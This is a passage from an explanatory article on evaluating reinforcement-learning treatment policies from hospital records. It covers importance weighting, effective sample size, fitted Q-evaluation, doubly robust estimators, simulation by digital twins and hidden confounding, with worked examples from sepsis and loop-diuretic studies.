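Other critics argued in 2019 that the duty to do no harm sets a far higher standard for such a system than for software that plans warehouse shipping. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues warned in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) that AI systems can reproduce bad practice if researchers use them improperly. The evidence was too weak to establish that the AI Clinician's policy was better than the doctors', though these criticisms did not show that it was worse.

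### Recent effective sample sizes

Effective sample sizes can be very small even in larger databases. Matsson learned a policy for rheumatoid arthritis and evaluated it on an average of 779 patients, but the average effective sample size was 3. It rose to 5 when the policy gave every treatment at least a 1% chance, so that one disagreement no longer removed a patient. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports an effective sample size of 0.21% of the patients in a stroke registry. *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation* (Volkers, Smit and Krijthe) reports that a large difference between a learned ventilation policy and doctors' practice made the estimates unreliable.

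Researchers still regularly use weighted importance sampling. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) applied it to 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to the Boston database. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) used it as one of three measures on MIMIC-IV data. The number of patients in such a test set is a poor guide to the precision of the result unless the effective sample size is also reported.

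### Estimating the clinicians' policy

Without saved probabilities like those from HeartSteps, analysts have to estimate $b$, and small errors multiply over a long course of treatment. If the true probability is 0.50 at each decision and the estimate is 0.45, the weight after 20 decisions is too large by a factor of $(0.50/0.45)^{20}$, or about 8.2. After five decisions, the factor is only 1.7. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes only the error that all patients share, so patients with 20 decisions would still count for nearly five times too much compared with patients with five.

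The model therefore has to be well *calibrated*, meaning that when it gives a treatment a 20% probability, doctors choose that treatment in about 20% of such cases. A model can be good at predicting the most likely treatment and still be poorly calibrated. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that neural networks gave poorly calibrated probabilities for sepsis treatment. A much simpler method, which finds the most similar past cases and counts how often doctors gave each treatment, was better calibrated and produced better value estimates.

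The weights also depend on how much of the patient's history the model includes. For arthritis, Matsson compared a model that used only the previous treatment with models that used more of the patient's history. The simpler model gave lower probabilities to the treatments doctors actually chose, and the resulting weights grew much faster with each decision. In a simulation with known true probabilities, simplified models also introduced errors into the weights, and these errors grew with the length of the trajectory.

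### Clipping weights and lower bounds

Analysts often *clip* extreme weights, for example by treating any ratio above 20 as 20. This stops one patient from dominating the estimate but introduces bias, because patients who should count heavily no longer do. In the example with 50% agreement, clipping the whole weight at 20 would reduce a matching patient's influence by a factor of more than 50,000, making the estimate stable but almost unrelated to the policy's value.

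If a deterministic policy disagrees with the doctor, the true ratio is zero, so the patient does not contribute to the estimate. Raising very small ratios to 1/20 makes that patient count, even though they did not receive the recommended treatment. When this happens often, the estimate depends partly on treatments that the policy would not have given.

Another approach is to accept the uncertainty and calculate a value that the policy is very likely to exceed. In 2015, Philip Thomas and colleagues developed such *high-confidence lower bounds* for importance sampling. The simplest bound of this type, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how they work. Score survival as 1 and death as 0, and let $c$ be the largest possible weight. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

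$$V^\pi\ \ge\ \hat V_{\text{ordinary}}-c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 patients, 20 decisions and 90% agreement, $c$ is 8.2, and the amount to subtract for 95% confidence is 0.10. If the estimated survival rate is 80%, the true rate is therefore at least 70%, with 95% confidence. With 50% agreement, the amount to subtract is about 12,800, so the lower bound is far below zero and tells us nothing about survival. Thomas and colleagues obtained tighter bounds by capping the largest weighted returns before averaging. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the expected capped return is also a lower bound on the policy's value.

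To choose the AI Clinician's policy, Komorowski and colleagues built 500 candidate models and selected the one whose policy had the highest 95% lower bound. Selecting the highest of many bounds favours candidates whose bounds are high by chance, so the separate test database is important. The researchers calculated the bounds by *bootstrapping*, which draws many new samples from the patients in the data and records how much the estimate varies. Bootstrapping cannot account for kinds of patients who are absent from the original sample. If the three patients who have all the weight survived, every new sample that includes any of them gives a perfect score. With a true death rate of 20%, all three would survive about half the time.

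Each of these bounds also depends on the weights being correct. If the model of the clinicians' policy is wrong, or if the clinicians acted on unrecorded information, the true value can lie well below a 95% bound.

### Policies designed to be evaluated

Researchers can also consider how well a policy can be evaluated when they choose it. Gottesman and colleagues recommend staying close to doctors' practice and allowing more than one treatment in each state, so that more patients have a weight above zero. In their view, records can help doctors copy "the best doctors at their best moments", but cannot reveal a wonderful treatment that no one tried. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) chooses among sepsis policies using both estimated value and effective sample size, which must be at least 200.

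Matsson starts from the clinicians' policy instead of restraining a learned one. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the patient, sorts patients into groups and estimates how often doctors give each treatment in each group. The new policy keeps only the $k$ most common treatments and chooses among them in proportion to how often doctors do. With $k=1$ it always gives the most common treatment. A bolder version looks at the $k$ most common treatments and gives the one with the best recorded outcome. The results for sepsis include these policies, three that standard algorithms learned and one that picks treatments at random:

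| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common treatments | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best recorded outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 83.0 | 19 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 6.5 |
| Deep Q-network | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Random treatment has the highest estimate because its effective sample size is so small. If survival scores 100 and death −100, the doctors' 71.6 corresponds to a death rate of about 14%, so an estimate that depends on one or two patients will usually be close to 100, whatever the policy. Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data and also found cases in which random policies beat learned ones. Their results changed with the evaluation method and the reward.

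The policy that keeps the three most common treatments has much stronger support. Its estimated value is 3.5 points higher than the doctors', equivalent to about 1.7 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Across Matsson's repeated runs, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 73.7 to 76.6 for this policy and from 70.7 to 72.2 for the doctors. The gain is believable, though it could still reflect differences between patients that the decision tree missed.

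A language model poses an extra difficulty, because a recommendation in free text has no stated probability to put into a weight. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a small language model to imitate doctors' doses. They restricted its output to codes for the 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid, so they could read off the exact probability of each one. The system draws eight suggestions from the model. A separate value estimator, trained by a method like implicit Q-learning, then ranks them, and the system recommends the highest. If $F(a)$ is the total probability of all treatments ranked no higher than $a$, and $F^-(a)$ is the total for those ranked strictly lower, the policy is

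$$\pi(a\mid s)=F(a)^8-F^-(a)^8$$

The system draws its suggestions from a model of doctors' behaviour, but recommending the highest-ranked of eight suggestions can still produce a policy far from what doctors do. If the treatment ranked first overall has a 20% chance of appearing in each draw, the system recommends it $1-0.8^8$, or 83%, of the time. If doctors give treatments from the lower-ranked half 50% of the time, the system recommends one of them only 0.4% of the time.

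On 500 held-out patients from the Boston database, who averaged fewer than ten decisions each, the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. This was after clipping each ratio to between 1/20 and 20, which changed 47% of them. Pei and colleagues also tested a network trained only to imitate doctors, but adjusted to favour the doctors' more common choices more strongly. Measured against their main model of the doctors, its effective sample size was still only about 2.5. Knowing the learned policy's probabilities exactly removes one source of error, but it does not make the policy's choices overlap with the doctors'.

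Pei and colleagues' main estimate combines the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. On a scale from −1 to 1, the system's estimated score was 0.88 and the doctors' was 0.67, a difference of 0.21 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.30). But because of discounting, a policy that saved every patient would score only about 0.92. If the 0.88 were accurate, deaths would fall from 15% to roughly 2%, which is hard to believe of a change in fluids and vasopressors.

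At a second hospital, in Beijing, they required overlap in advance. They mixed each policy with the clinicians' policy:

$$\pi_{\text{mixed}}(a\mid s)=b(a\mid s)+\lambda\,\bigl[\pi(a\mid s)-b(a\mid s)\bigr]$$

With λ at 0.1, a treatment that doctors give 20% of the time and the learned policy gives 80% of the time gets a probability of 26%. The team chose the largest λ that kept the effective sample size at every step to at least ten patients and at least 10% of the patients used for calibration. They also required that no ratio needed clipping, and lowered λ further for individual states where necessary. Among the 571 patients, the estimated gain over doctors fell to 0.06, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.17. The hospital, the patients and the range of treatments also differed, so the overlap requirement may not explain the whole drop.

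A policy that stays close to current practice can be evaluated more accurately from past records, but it has less room to improve on that practice. In the example with 20 decisions and 10,000 patients, suppose doctors split evenly between two treatments at each decision, and a new policy gives the better treatment with probability $(1+\lambda)/2$. The average squared weight is then $(1+\lambda^2)^{20}$, and the effective sample size is approximately the number of patients divided by this value. If every better choice adds the same benefit, the policy achieves a fraction λ of the greatest possible gain over current practice.

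| Chance of giving the better treatment | Share of the possible gain | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | about 8,200 |
| 60% | 20% | about 4,600 |
| 75% | 50% | about 115 |
| 100% | 100% | less than 1 |

Moving from 60% to 75% multiplies the gain by two and a half but cuts the effective sample size by a factor of about 40. We can therefore use the records to estimate the gain from a modest change fairly precisely, but we can hardly evaluate the policy that would help patients most.

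## Estimating a policy's value by predicting outcomes

Importance weights work badly for a policy that differs greatly from what doctors did, because hardly any patients received the whole course of treatment the policy would give. Another approach uses regression to predict outcomes. It learns from single decisions, so it can use data from patients whose doctors followed the policy only part of the time. The Bellman equation combines the predictions into an estimate for the whole course.

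### Fitted Q-evaluation

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced *fitted Q-evaluation* to check whether a policy learned from records would keep within set limits, such as how often a simulated racing car may brake. Each record $i$ has a state $s_i$, a treatment $a_i$, a reward $r_i$ and a next state $s'_i$. To evaluate a fixed policy π, the algorithm goes through these steps:

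1. Start with a prediction of zero for every state and treatment, $Q_0(s,a)=0$.
2. Give each record a target, $y_i=r_i+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s'_i)\,Q_{k-1}(s'_i,a')$. If the trajectory ended there, the target is just the reward.
3. Fit a regression that predicts $y_i$ from $s_i$ and $a_i$, and call it $Q_k$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $k$ reaches a chosen number of rounds, $K$.
5. Average the predictions over the $n$ patients' starting states:

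$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_{i,1})\,Q_K(s_{i,1},a)$$

After $k$ rounds, the regression predicts the total reward over the next $k$ steps, so $K$ should be at least the number of decisions in the longest course of treatment.

For example, suppose survival scores 1 and death scores 0, with no discounting. Among patients in shock on their second and last day of treatment, 80% of those who get a vasopressor survive, compared with 60% of the others. The learned policy would always give these patients the drug. One woman received fluid on the first day, was in shock on the second, got no vasopressor and died. Importance sampling gives her a weight of zero. In fitted Q-evaluation, her first-day record has a target of 0.8, the chance of survival if the policy had taken over on the second day, so that record still helps to estimate the effect of early fluid.

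This is why the method has less variance than reweighting. In the earlier example with 10,000 patients, 20 decisions and 50% agreement, probably nobody received the policy's whole course of treatment, but at each decision about 5,000 patients received the treatment the policy would give. If the policy would lead patients through the same mix of states as the doctors' treatment did, and every state has plenty of records, the estimate is about as precise as one from 5,000 patients who followed the policy throughout.

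### Where the bias enters

The predictions can be wrong on average, however many patients there are. Le and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error is no larger than

$$\frac{\gamma^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\left(\sqrt{\beta}\,(2d+\varepsilon)+\frac{2\gamma^{K/2}C}{(1-\gamma)^{1/2}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the error that remains when the chosen type of regression fits the targets as well as it can. A straight line, for instance, cannot fit a pattern in which a moderate dose is better than both a small one and a large one. The coefficient β measures how far a policy could take patients from the states and treatments that are common in the records. The sampling error ε shrinks as records accumulate. The last term, in which $C$ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, shrinks with more rounds.

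More data does not reduce $d$ or β. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the brackets is about 995, so a misfit of one point would allow an error of almost 2,000 points, even if β were 1 and there were no other errors. The AI Clinician's scale covers only 200 points. Real errors are usually much smaller than this worst case, but analysts cannot easily tell how much smaller. Jiang and Li (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of bias is generally hard to quantify from the data.

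Poor overlap is also easier to miss with outcome prediction than with reweighting. An analyst who reweights can detect it from an average weight well below 1, but a regression extrapolates from other patients and its estimate shows no sign of the problem. Analysts who use fitted Q-evaluation therefore still need to check how often doctors gave the treatments that the policy would give.

### Why the values from training mislead

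An analyst can estimate a policy's value without a separate evaluation by averaging Q-learning's estimated values over the starting states, but the result tends to be too high because training favours treatments that did well by chance. If the analyst instead estimates the chosen treatment's value from new patients, the error is zero on average, because those patients' results did not affect the choice.

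Fitted Q-evaluation has this advantage when it is run on records that were not used in training. The policy is fixed, and the targets use the value of the treatment the policy would choose next instead of the maximum value over treatments. On the training records, its estimates would reflect much of the same chance variation as the values from training. In a stroke registry, Rhee found that the values from training were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

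### Correcting the predictions with weights

A *doubly robust* estimator starts with predicted outcomes and uses importance weights to correct them. Take a single decision, with $\hat Q(s,a)$ as the predicted outcome. Adding and subtracting the prediction changes nothing, so for any predictions, good or bad,

$$V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a)\Bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[r-\hat Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

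The first term is the average prediction under the policy, which requires only the patients' states. The second is the average error of the predictions among patients treated by the policy. Nobody has observed such patients, but reweighting can estimate this average from the patients whom doctors treated. With $\hat b$ as the estimated clinicians' policy, this gives

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat Q(s_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\hat b(a_i\mid s_i)}\bigl(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

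If $b$ and $Q$ are the true probabilities and outcomes, the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{b(a\mid s)}{\hat b(a\mid s)}-1\right)\bigl(Q(s,a)-\hat Q(s,a)\bigr)\right]$$

The bias is then the error in the weights times the error in the predictions, so it is zero if either error is zero. If the weights are 10% too large and the predictions are 5 points too low, the bias is only half a point.

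Suppose a policy would give all of 1,000 patients an early vasopressor. Half of them are severely ill, and doctors gave the drug mostly to those patients. The outcome model ignores severity, so it predicts the average survival rate of everyone who received the drug, 330 out of 500, or 66%.

| | Less ill | Severely ill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Received the drug | 100 (20%) | 400 (80%) |
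| Survived with the drug | 90 (90%) | 240 (60%) |
| Survivors the model predicts | 66 | 264 |
| Survivors minus prediction | +24 | −24 |
| Importance weight | 5 | 1.25 |
| Weighted error | +120 | −30 |

The two groups are the same size, so the policy's true survival rate is 75%, halfway between 90% and 60%. The model's estimate of 66% is too low because most of the treated patients were severely ill. The weighted errors add up to 90. Dividing that by the 1,000 patients gives a correction of 9 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 66% to 75%.

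A correct model also protects the estimate against wrong weights. If the model correctly predicts 90% and 60% but the analyst wrongly gives every treated patient a weight of 2, the errors are zero in both groups and the estimate is still 75%. If the model ignores severity and the weights are also wrong, the +24 and −24 cancel out and the estimate stays at 66%.

Predictions can also reduce the estimate's standard error. In this example, it is 4.5 percentage points for ordinary importance sampling and 2.3 for the doubly robust estimate, even with the wrong model. But dividing by the sum of the weights would reduce importance sampling's standard error to 2.1 without any predictions, so the main benefit of the doubly robust estimate here is protection against bias.

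### From one decision to a sequence

Jiang and Li extend the method to sequences by working backwards from the last decision. If $\hat V(s)$ is the predicted value of a state under the policy and $\rho_t$ is the ratio $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)/\hat b(a_t\mid s_t)$, the estimate from decision $t$ onwards is

$$\hat V_t^{\text{DR}}=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\bigl(r_t+\gamma\hat V_{t+1}^{\text{DR}}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr)$$

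with a value of zero after the last decision. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write the estimator as a single sum. With $w_t$ as the product of the ratios up to decision $t$, one patient's contribution is

$$\hat V(s_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}w_t\bigl(r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr)$$

Each term in the sum compares the prediction before a treatment with the reward and the prediction after it.

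An estimator is *consistent* if it approaches the true value as the number of patients grows. Given overlap and states that record everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, the doubly robust estimator is consistent if, at every decision, the estimated clinicians' policy is correct, the predicted values under the learned policy are correct, or both. The first condition holds automatically when a system saved its treatment probabilities, as HeartSteps did. Jiang and Li prove that the estimate is then unbiased for any number of patients, as long as the predictions and the learned policy come from separate records.

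Thomas and Brunskill also divide the weights at each step by their total, as in weighted importance sampling. They prove that this *weighted doubly robust* estimator is consistent no matter how poor the predictions are, provided that the treatment probabilities are known and overlap holds. The proof also assumes either that a single policy produced all the data and the number of steps is finite, or that the weights have an upper limit.

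Consistency helps little when the policy and doctors often disagree. With 10,000 patients and 50% agreement, about 5,000 patients can help correct the predictions for the first decision, 2,500 for the second and ten for the tenth, and each of those ten has a weight of 1,024. By the fourteenth decision there are probably no matching patients left, and the estimate depends on the outcome model alone. Even perfect predictions would leave some variance, because patients who receive the same treatment in the same state can have different outcomes. Thomas and Brunskill therefore developed another estimator, MAGIC, which blends the weighted doubly robust estimate with a purely model-based one to minimise the estimated error.

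### Choosing between candidate policies

Researchers usually train many policies with different settings and must choose one. To help with this choice, an estimator must rank the policies correctly, but its value estimates can be off. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that earlier papers tested their estimators under such different conditions that it was hard to know which estimator to use.

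*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) compared several ways of estimating a policy's value on a simulated sepsis task, where the true value could be calculated. Each simulated patient had four vital signs, and some had diabetes. At each of up to 20 steps, a policy could turn antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation on or off. Survival scored 1 and death −1. Tang and Wiens trained 96 policies on 10,000 patients, evaluated them on another 10,000, and repeated the experiment ten times. A *rank correlation* of 1 means that the estimates put the policies in their true order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

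| Method | Rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Model of how patients change | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.64 |
| Values from training | below 0.3 |

The doubly robust method ranked policies less accurately than either of the methods it combined. It sometimes chose a policy whose value was more than 0.5 below the best policy's, equivalent to roughly 25 extra deaths per 100 patients. The model-based method's value estimates were useless, because almost all of them were near zero, but it still ranked the policies fairly well.

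Fitted Q-evaluation requires a new series of regressions for every candidate policy. To save time, Tang and Wiens used weighted importance sampling to narrow 96 policies to 24, then applied fitted Q-evaluation only to those. The policy they chose this way was at least as good as the one chosen by applying fitted Q-evaluation to all 96, except when there were only about 500 patients for evaluation.

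Conditions in the main test were favourable because the simulated doctors chose treatments at random, which guarantees overlap. When they instead chose near-optimal treatments and picked at random only 10% of the time, the selected policies were slightly worse. In every version the recorded state was complete, which is rarely true of hospital records.

Tang and Wiens note that two other groups had tested fitted Q-evaluation on simulated control tasks. One found it useful for choosing settings, and the other found that it ranked policies best among several methods. On hospital data, researchers don't know the true ranking, and the methods can contradict each other. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, tested language models on 725 sepsis cases, with and without access to a model that predicts how patients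 respond to treatment. Access lowered the doubly robust estimate for Gemini-3-Flash from 8.17 to 4.05 but raised the weighted importance sampling estimate from 9.09 to 10.01. Whether access appeared to help or harm therefore depended on the estimator. Some researchers have given up on such estimates for sepsis. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), for example, does without them, arguing that an obviously bad policy can get a very high score.

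### The loop-diuretic study

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combined many of these methods in one procedure. Loop diuretics make the kidneys excrete more salt and water, which helps patients who are short of breath because of fluid in the lungs. Doctors disagree about when to start and stop them. The study covered 36,570 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital in which the patient needed oxygen on the first day. The only decision, made daily for up to eight days, was whether to give a loop diuretic.

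The researchers set aside all 6,805 admissions from 2019 for the final test and used the 29,765 from 2015 to 2018 for development. They randomly split the development data into training and validation sets ten times, because Allen Nie and colleagues had found that the best settings can depend on how the data are split. For each split, a neural network condensed 243 measurements per patient per day, and a clustering algorithm sorted the results into 20 to 160 states. The researchers chose the definition of the states along with the other settings, and ended up with 60 states.

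They trained policies with batch constraints and a penalty for uncertainty. To choose among the settings, they averaged the weighted importance sampling results across the ten splits and ruled out policies whose effective sample size was too small. Then they retrained the policy on all the development data. In 36 of the 60 states, where the choice didn't seem to affect the outcome much, the policy left the decision to doctors. In 22 states, it recommended what most doctors did. In the remaining two, it always recommended the drug, although doctors gave it only about 35% of the time.

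On the 2019 patients, the estimated death rate was 6.2% under the doctors and 5.7% under the policy, a difference of 0.52 percentage points (95% interval −0.03 to 1.05). The effective sample size was 3,168, far larger than in the sepsis studies, mainly because the policy stayed close to ordinary practice. Among the 2,152 admissions that passed through either of the two unusual states, the estimated death rate was 3.8% under the doctors and 2.2% under the policy, with an effective sample size of 550.

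That is about 34 fewer deaths in this subgroup, compared with about 35 among all test patients. Almost all the estimated benefit therefore comes from two states, where the policy would have to prevent about four in ten deaths. These patients tended to be older and to have mild kidney problems, which Lee and colleagues suggest may explain why doctors hesitated to give the drug. If the doctors' reasons were only partly recorded, the true benefit could be much smaller.

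Lee and colleagues also report that the estimated mortality under their model of the doctors' policy matched the actual 6.2%. This is a weak test, because the effective sample size in that calculation equalled the number of patients. All the weights were therefore equal, and the estimate had to match the observed death rate.

Removing parts of the procedure was a more informative check. When the policy no longer left unimportant decisions to doctors, no candidate had an effective sample size of even 10% of the validation set. With a single data split and a single definition of the states, the worst resulting policy had an estimated death rate of 7.5%, higher than the doctors' rate. The same records can therefore produce a policy that looks helpful or harmful, depending on choices that many papers barely mention.

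### Evaluation inside a simulated patient

Researchers can also build a model of how patients respond to treatment and run the policy inside it. Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *EHR-MPC*, trained such a model, a *digital twin*, on the records of 36,930 intensive care patients from eight hospitals in the Mass General Brigham health system in the United States. It predicts the next event in a medical record, such as a blood test result or a drug dose, in the way a language model predicts the next word.

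To plan treatment, the system uses this model to simulate the next 24 hours under different options involving vasopressors, antibiotics and corticosteroids, and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. It then repeats the process with new data. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. The goal can be a lower risk of death or a better score for organ function, and doctors can change it without retraining the model.

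Pickard and colleagues evaluated the system on sepsis patients using weighted importance sampling and simulations run by the digital twin. Under weighted importance sampling, the system did about as well as a policy from ordinary Q-learning, and both did better than the doctors. In the simulations, it did consistently better than the Q-learning policy.

The simulation result is partly circular, because the same model is used to choose the treatments and to evaluate them. If the model wrongly predicts that a drug saves lives, the planner will choose the drug and the evaluation will wrongly show a benefit. In one of their own tests, the researchers inserted repeated doses of corticosteroids into the records of very ill patients, and the predicted risk of death fell from 38% with one dose to 12% with twenty. An effect this large is hard to believe when doctors still disagree about who should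 get steroids after more than 60 randomised trials. When the goal was to reduce deaths, the planner recommended more steroids than the doctors gave. Pickard and colleagues point out that this fits a recent review of trials, which found that steroids probably reduce deaths. The review supports the direction of the recommendation but not the size of the simulated benefit.

To deal with the circularity, they planned with a version of the model saved 40% of the way through training and judged the results with a later version. The system performed modestly worse but still did better than the doctors, and they concluded that it was not merely exploiting a shared model. The test is too weak to support that conclusion, because both versions learned from the same records and probably share many errors.

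Suppose four treatments are equally good, and the planner's estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The treatment the planner picks will look about one point better than it is. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the planner's, its estimates will show no benefit on average, but if the correlation is 0.8, they will still show a benefit of about 0.8 points. We would therefore expect a modest drop from the planner's estimate to the judge's whether the benefit is real or comes mostly from shared errors.

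A stronger test would evaluate the policy with a different type of model, trained on records from other hospitals. Both models could still make the same mistake if the doctors in both sets of records chose treatments for the same unrecorded reasons.

### When estimators agree

Pickard and colleagues regard agreement between importance sampling and simulation as stronger evidence than either result alone. But their importance weights come from a model of the doctors' choices that uses the digital twin's summaries of the patients. If these summaries leave out something important, both evaluations can be wrong in the same way.

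Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 patients, the hospital had not recorded how ill the patients were. The analyst would see that half of them received the drug and that 66% of those survived. An outcome model would predict 66%. Every treated patient would have a weight of 2, so ordinary and weighted importance sampling would also give 66%, and the doubly robust correction would be zero. All four estimates would therefore be 66%, which is 9 percentage points too low.

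Such errors can also make a harmful policy look good. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simulation that hid some of the patients' diabetes measurements. The new policy was worse than the doctors' policy, but a standard estimator that did not account for the hidden information gave the new policy a higher value in every run. Its estimates also varied little between runs, so a narrow confidence interval would not have revealed the error.

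Disagreement between methods is more informative than agreement, because it shows that at least one estimate is wrong. Agreement can still rule out problems that affect only one method, such as a few patients with very large weights or a badly fitting regression. In the loop-diuretic study, fitted Q-evaluation, a model-based estimate and a weighted doubly robust estimate all showed improvements similar to the main result, which came from importance sampling. The benefit is therefore less likely to be an artifact of that method. But all four methods used the same patients, so all four estimates could be wrong if doctors withheld the drug from some of them for a reason missing from the records.

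## When sicker patients get different treatment: confounding

Doctors usually have a reason for giving or withholding a drug, and the reason often concerns how the patient is likely to fare. *Confounding by indication* occurs when an analyst credits a treatment with a difference that really comes from the kind of patient who receives it. The earlier example of 1,000 patients and an early vasopressor shows how misleading this can be once we add the patients who went without the drug:

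| | Less ill | Severely ill | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived with the drug | 90 of 100 (90%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 330 of 500 (66%) |
| Survived without it | 340 of 400 (85%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 390 of 500 (78%) |

The drug raises survival by 5 percentage points in less ill patients and by 10 in severely ill patients. But survival is 12 points lower among patients who received the drug than among those who did not, because four in five of the patients who received it were severely ill.

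If the hospital had not recorded severity, a learning algorithm would withhold the drug from everyone. The estimated survival rate under this policy would be 78%, compared with 72% under the doctors, but the actual rate would be 67.5%.

In the Korean stroke registry that Rhee analysed, some patients had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Those who received anticoagulants had a recurrence of some kind about one percentage point more often than those who did not, even after statistical adjustment. Anticoagulants are a standard way to prevent strokes in these patients, so Rhee does not interpret the result as harm. The treated patients had suffered more severe strokes, and only 527 patients had gone without the drugs, too few for a reliable comparison.

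### An assumption about every decision

Suppose two patients have the same recorded history and receive different treatments. Estimates from records assume that, on average, such patients would have fared equally well on the same treatment. Let $H_t$ be the recorded history up to decision $t$, $A_t$ the treatment the patient received, and $W_t(\bar a)$ everything that would happen from then on under a course of treatment $\bar a$. The assumption is

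$$A_t\perp W_t(\bar a)\mid H_t\qquad\text{for every decision } t \text{ and every course } \bar a$$

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, call this *sequential ignorability*. HeartSteps meets it by design. In hospital data, Namkoong and colleagues think it almost always fails, since clinicians act on how a patient looks and what the patient tells them, and little of that reaches the database.

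*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) splits the patient's state into a recorded part and a hidden part. Both parts affect the doctors' decisions and what happens to the patient next, but the learned policy can use only the recorded part. The correct importance weight would divide by the doctors' probability of giving the treatment to a patient in that hidden condition, but an analyst can estimate only the average probability across hidden conditions.

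The assumption has to hold at every decision, so it has more chances to fail over a long course of treatment. A hospital might record everything relevant on admission, but a doctor might change a dose the next day because of a nurse's unrecorded impression that the patient seemed confused. Small failures can also add up. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which half of all patients will survive and half will die, whatever treatment they get. Suppose that doctors can partly sense who will survive from signs that nobody records. At each decision, they give a useless drug to 59% of the patients who will survive and 41% of those who will die. Among patients who receive it once, 59% survive. Among those who receive it at four decisions in a row, 80% survive, and at ten in a row, 97%. Over ten decisions, reweighting would therefore estimate 97% survival if the drug is always given and 3%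 if it is never given, when the true figure for both is 50%. Data from more patients would not help, because the error comes from the doctors' hidden information and not from chance.

In this example, the same hidden signs influence every decision in the same direction, which is close to a worst case. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) shows that, in a simple linear model, the bias grows at most in proportion to the number of decisions if the effects of a disturbance fade from one step to the next, but can grow exponentially if they build up. A patient developing septic shock may be closer to the second case, since a small early setback can lead to larger ones. In the same model, the bias grows only with the logarithm of the strength of confounding at each step, so the number of decisions matters more than the strength.

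### Bounds on hidden confounding

Nobody can measure confounding by something missing from the data, but an analyst can ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Namkoong and colleagues vary a number called Γ. Take two patients with the same recorded history but different hidden circumstances, $u$ and $u'$. Γ limits how far their odds of getting treatment $a$ instead of $a'$ can differ:

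$$\frac{b(a\mid H_t,u)\,/\,b(a'\mid H_t,u)}{b(a\mid H_t,u')\,/\,b(a'\mid H_t,u')}\le\Gamma$$

With Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding, and with Γ = 2 the hidden circumstances can at most double the odds of treatment. In the vasopressor example, the odds of getting the drug are 4 to 1 for the severely ill and 1 to 4 for the less ill, so Γ is 16 if the hospital did not record severity.

For each Γ, the method finds the lowest and highest values of the policy that are compatible with the data. For example, the policy might be to give everyone the drug. Half the patients received it, and 66% of them survived. The other half didn't, so we don't know how many would have survived with it. If Γ = 2, their odds of surviving with the drug could be as low as half those of the treated patients, which would mean 49% survival. The lower bound is the average of 66% and 49%, or about 58%.

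| Γ | Survival if everyone gets the drug | Survival if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 78% |
| 2 | 58–73% | 71–83% |
| 3 | 53–76% | 66–85% |
| 16 | 38–81% | 48–88% |

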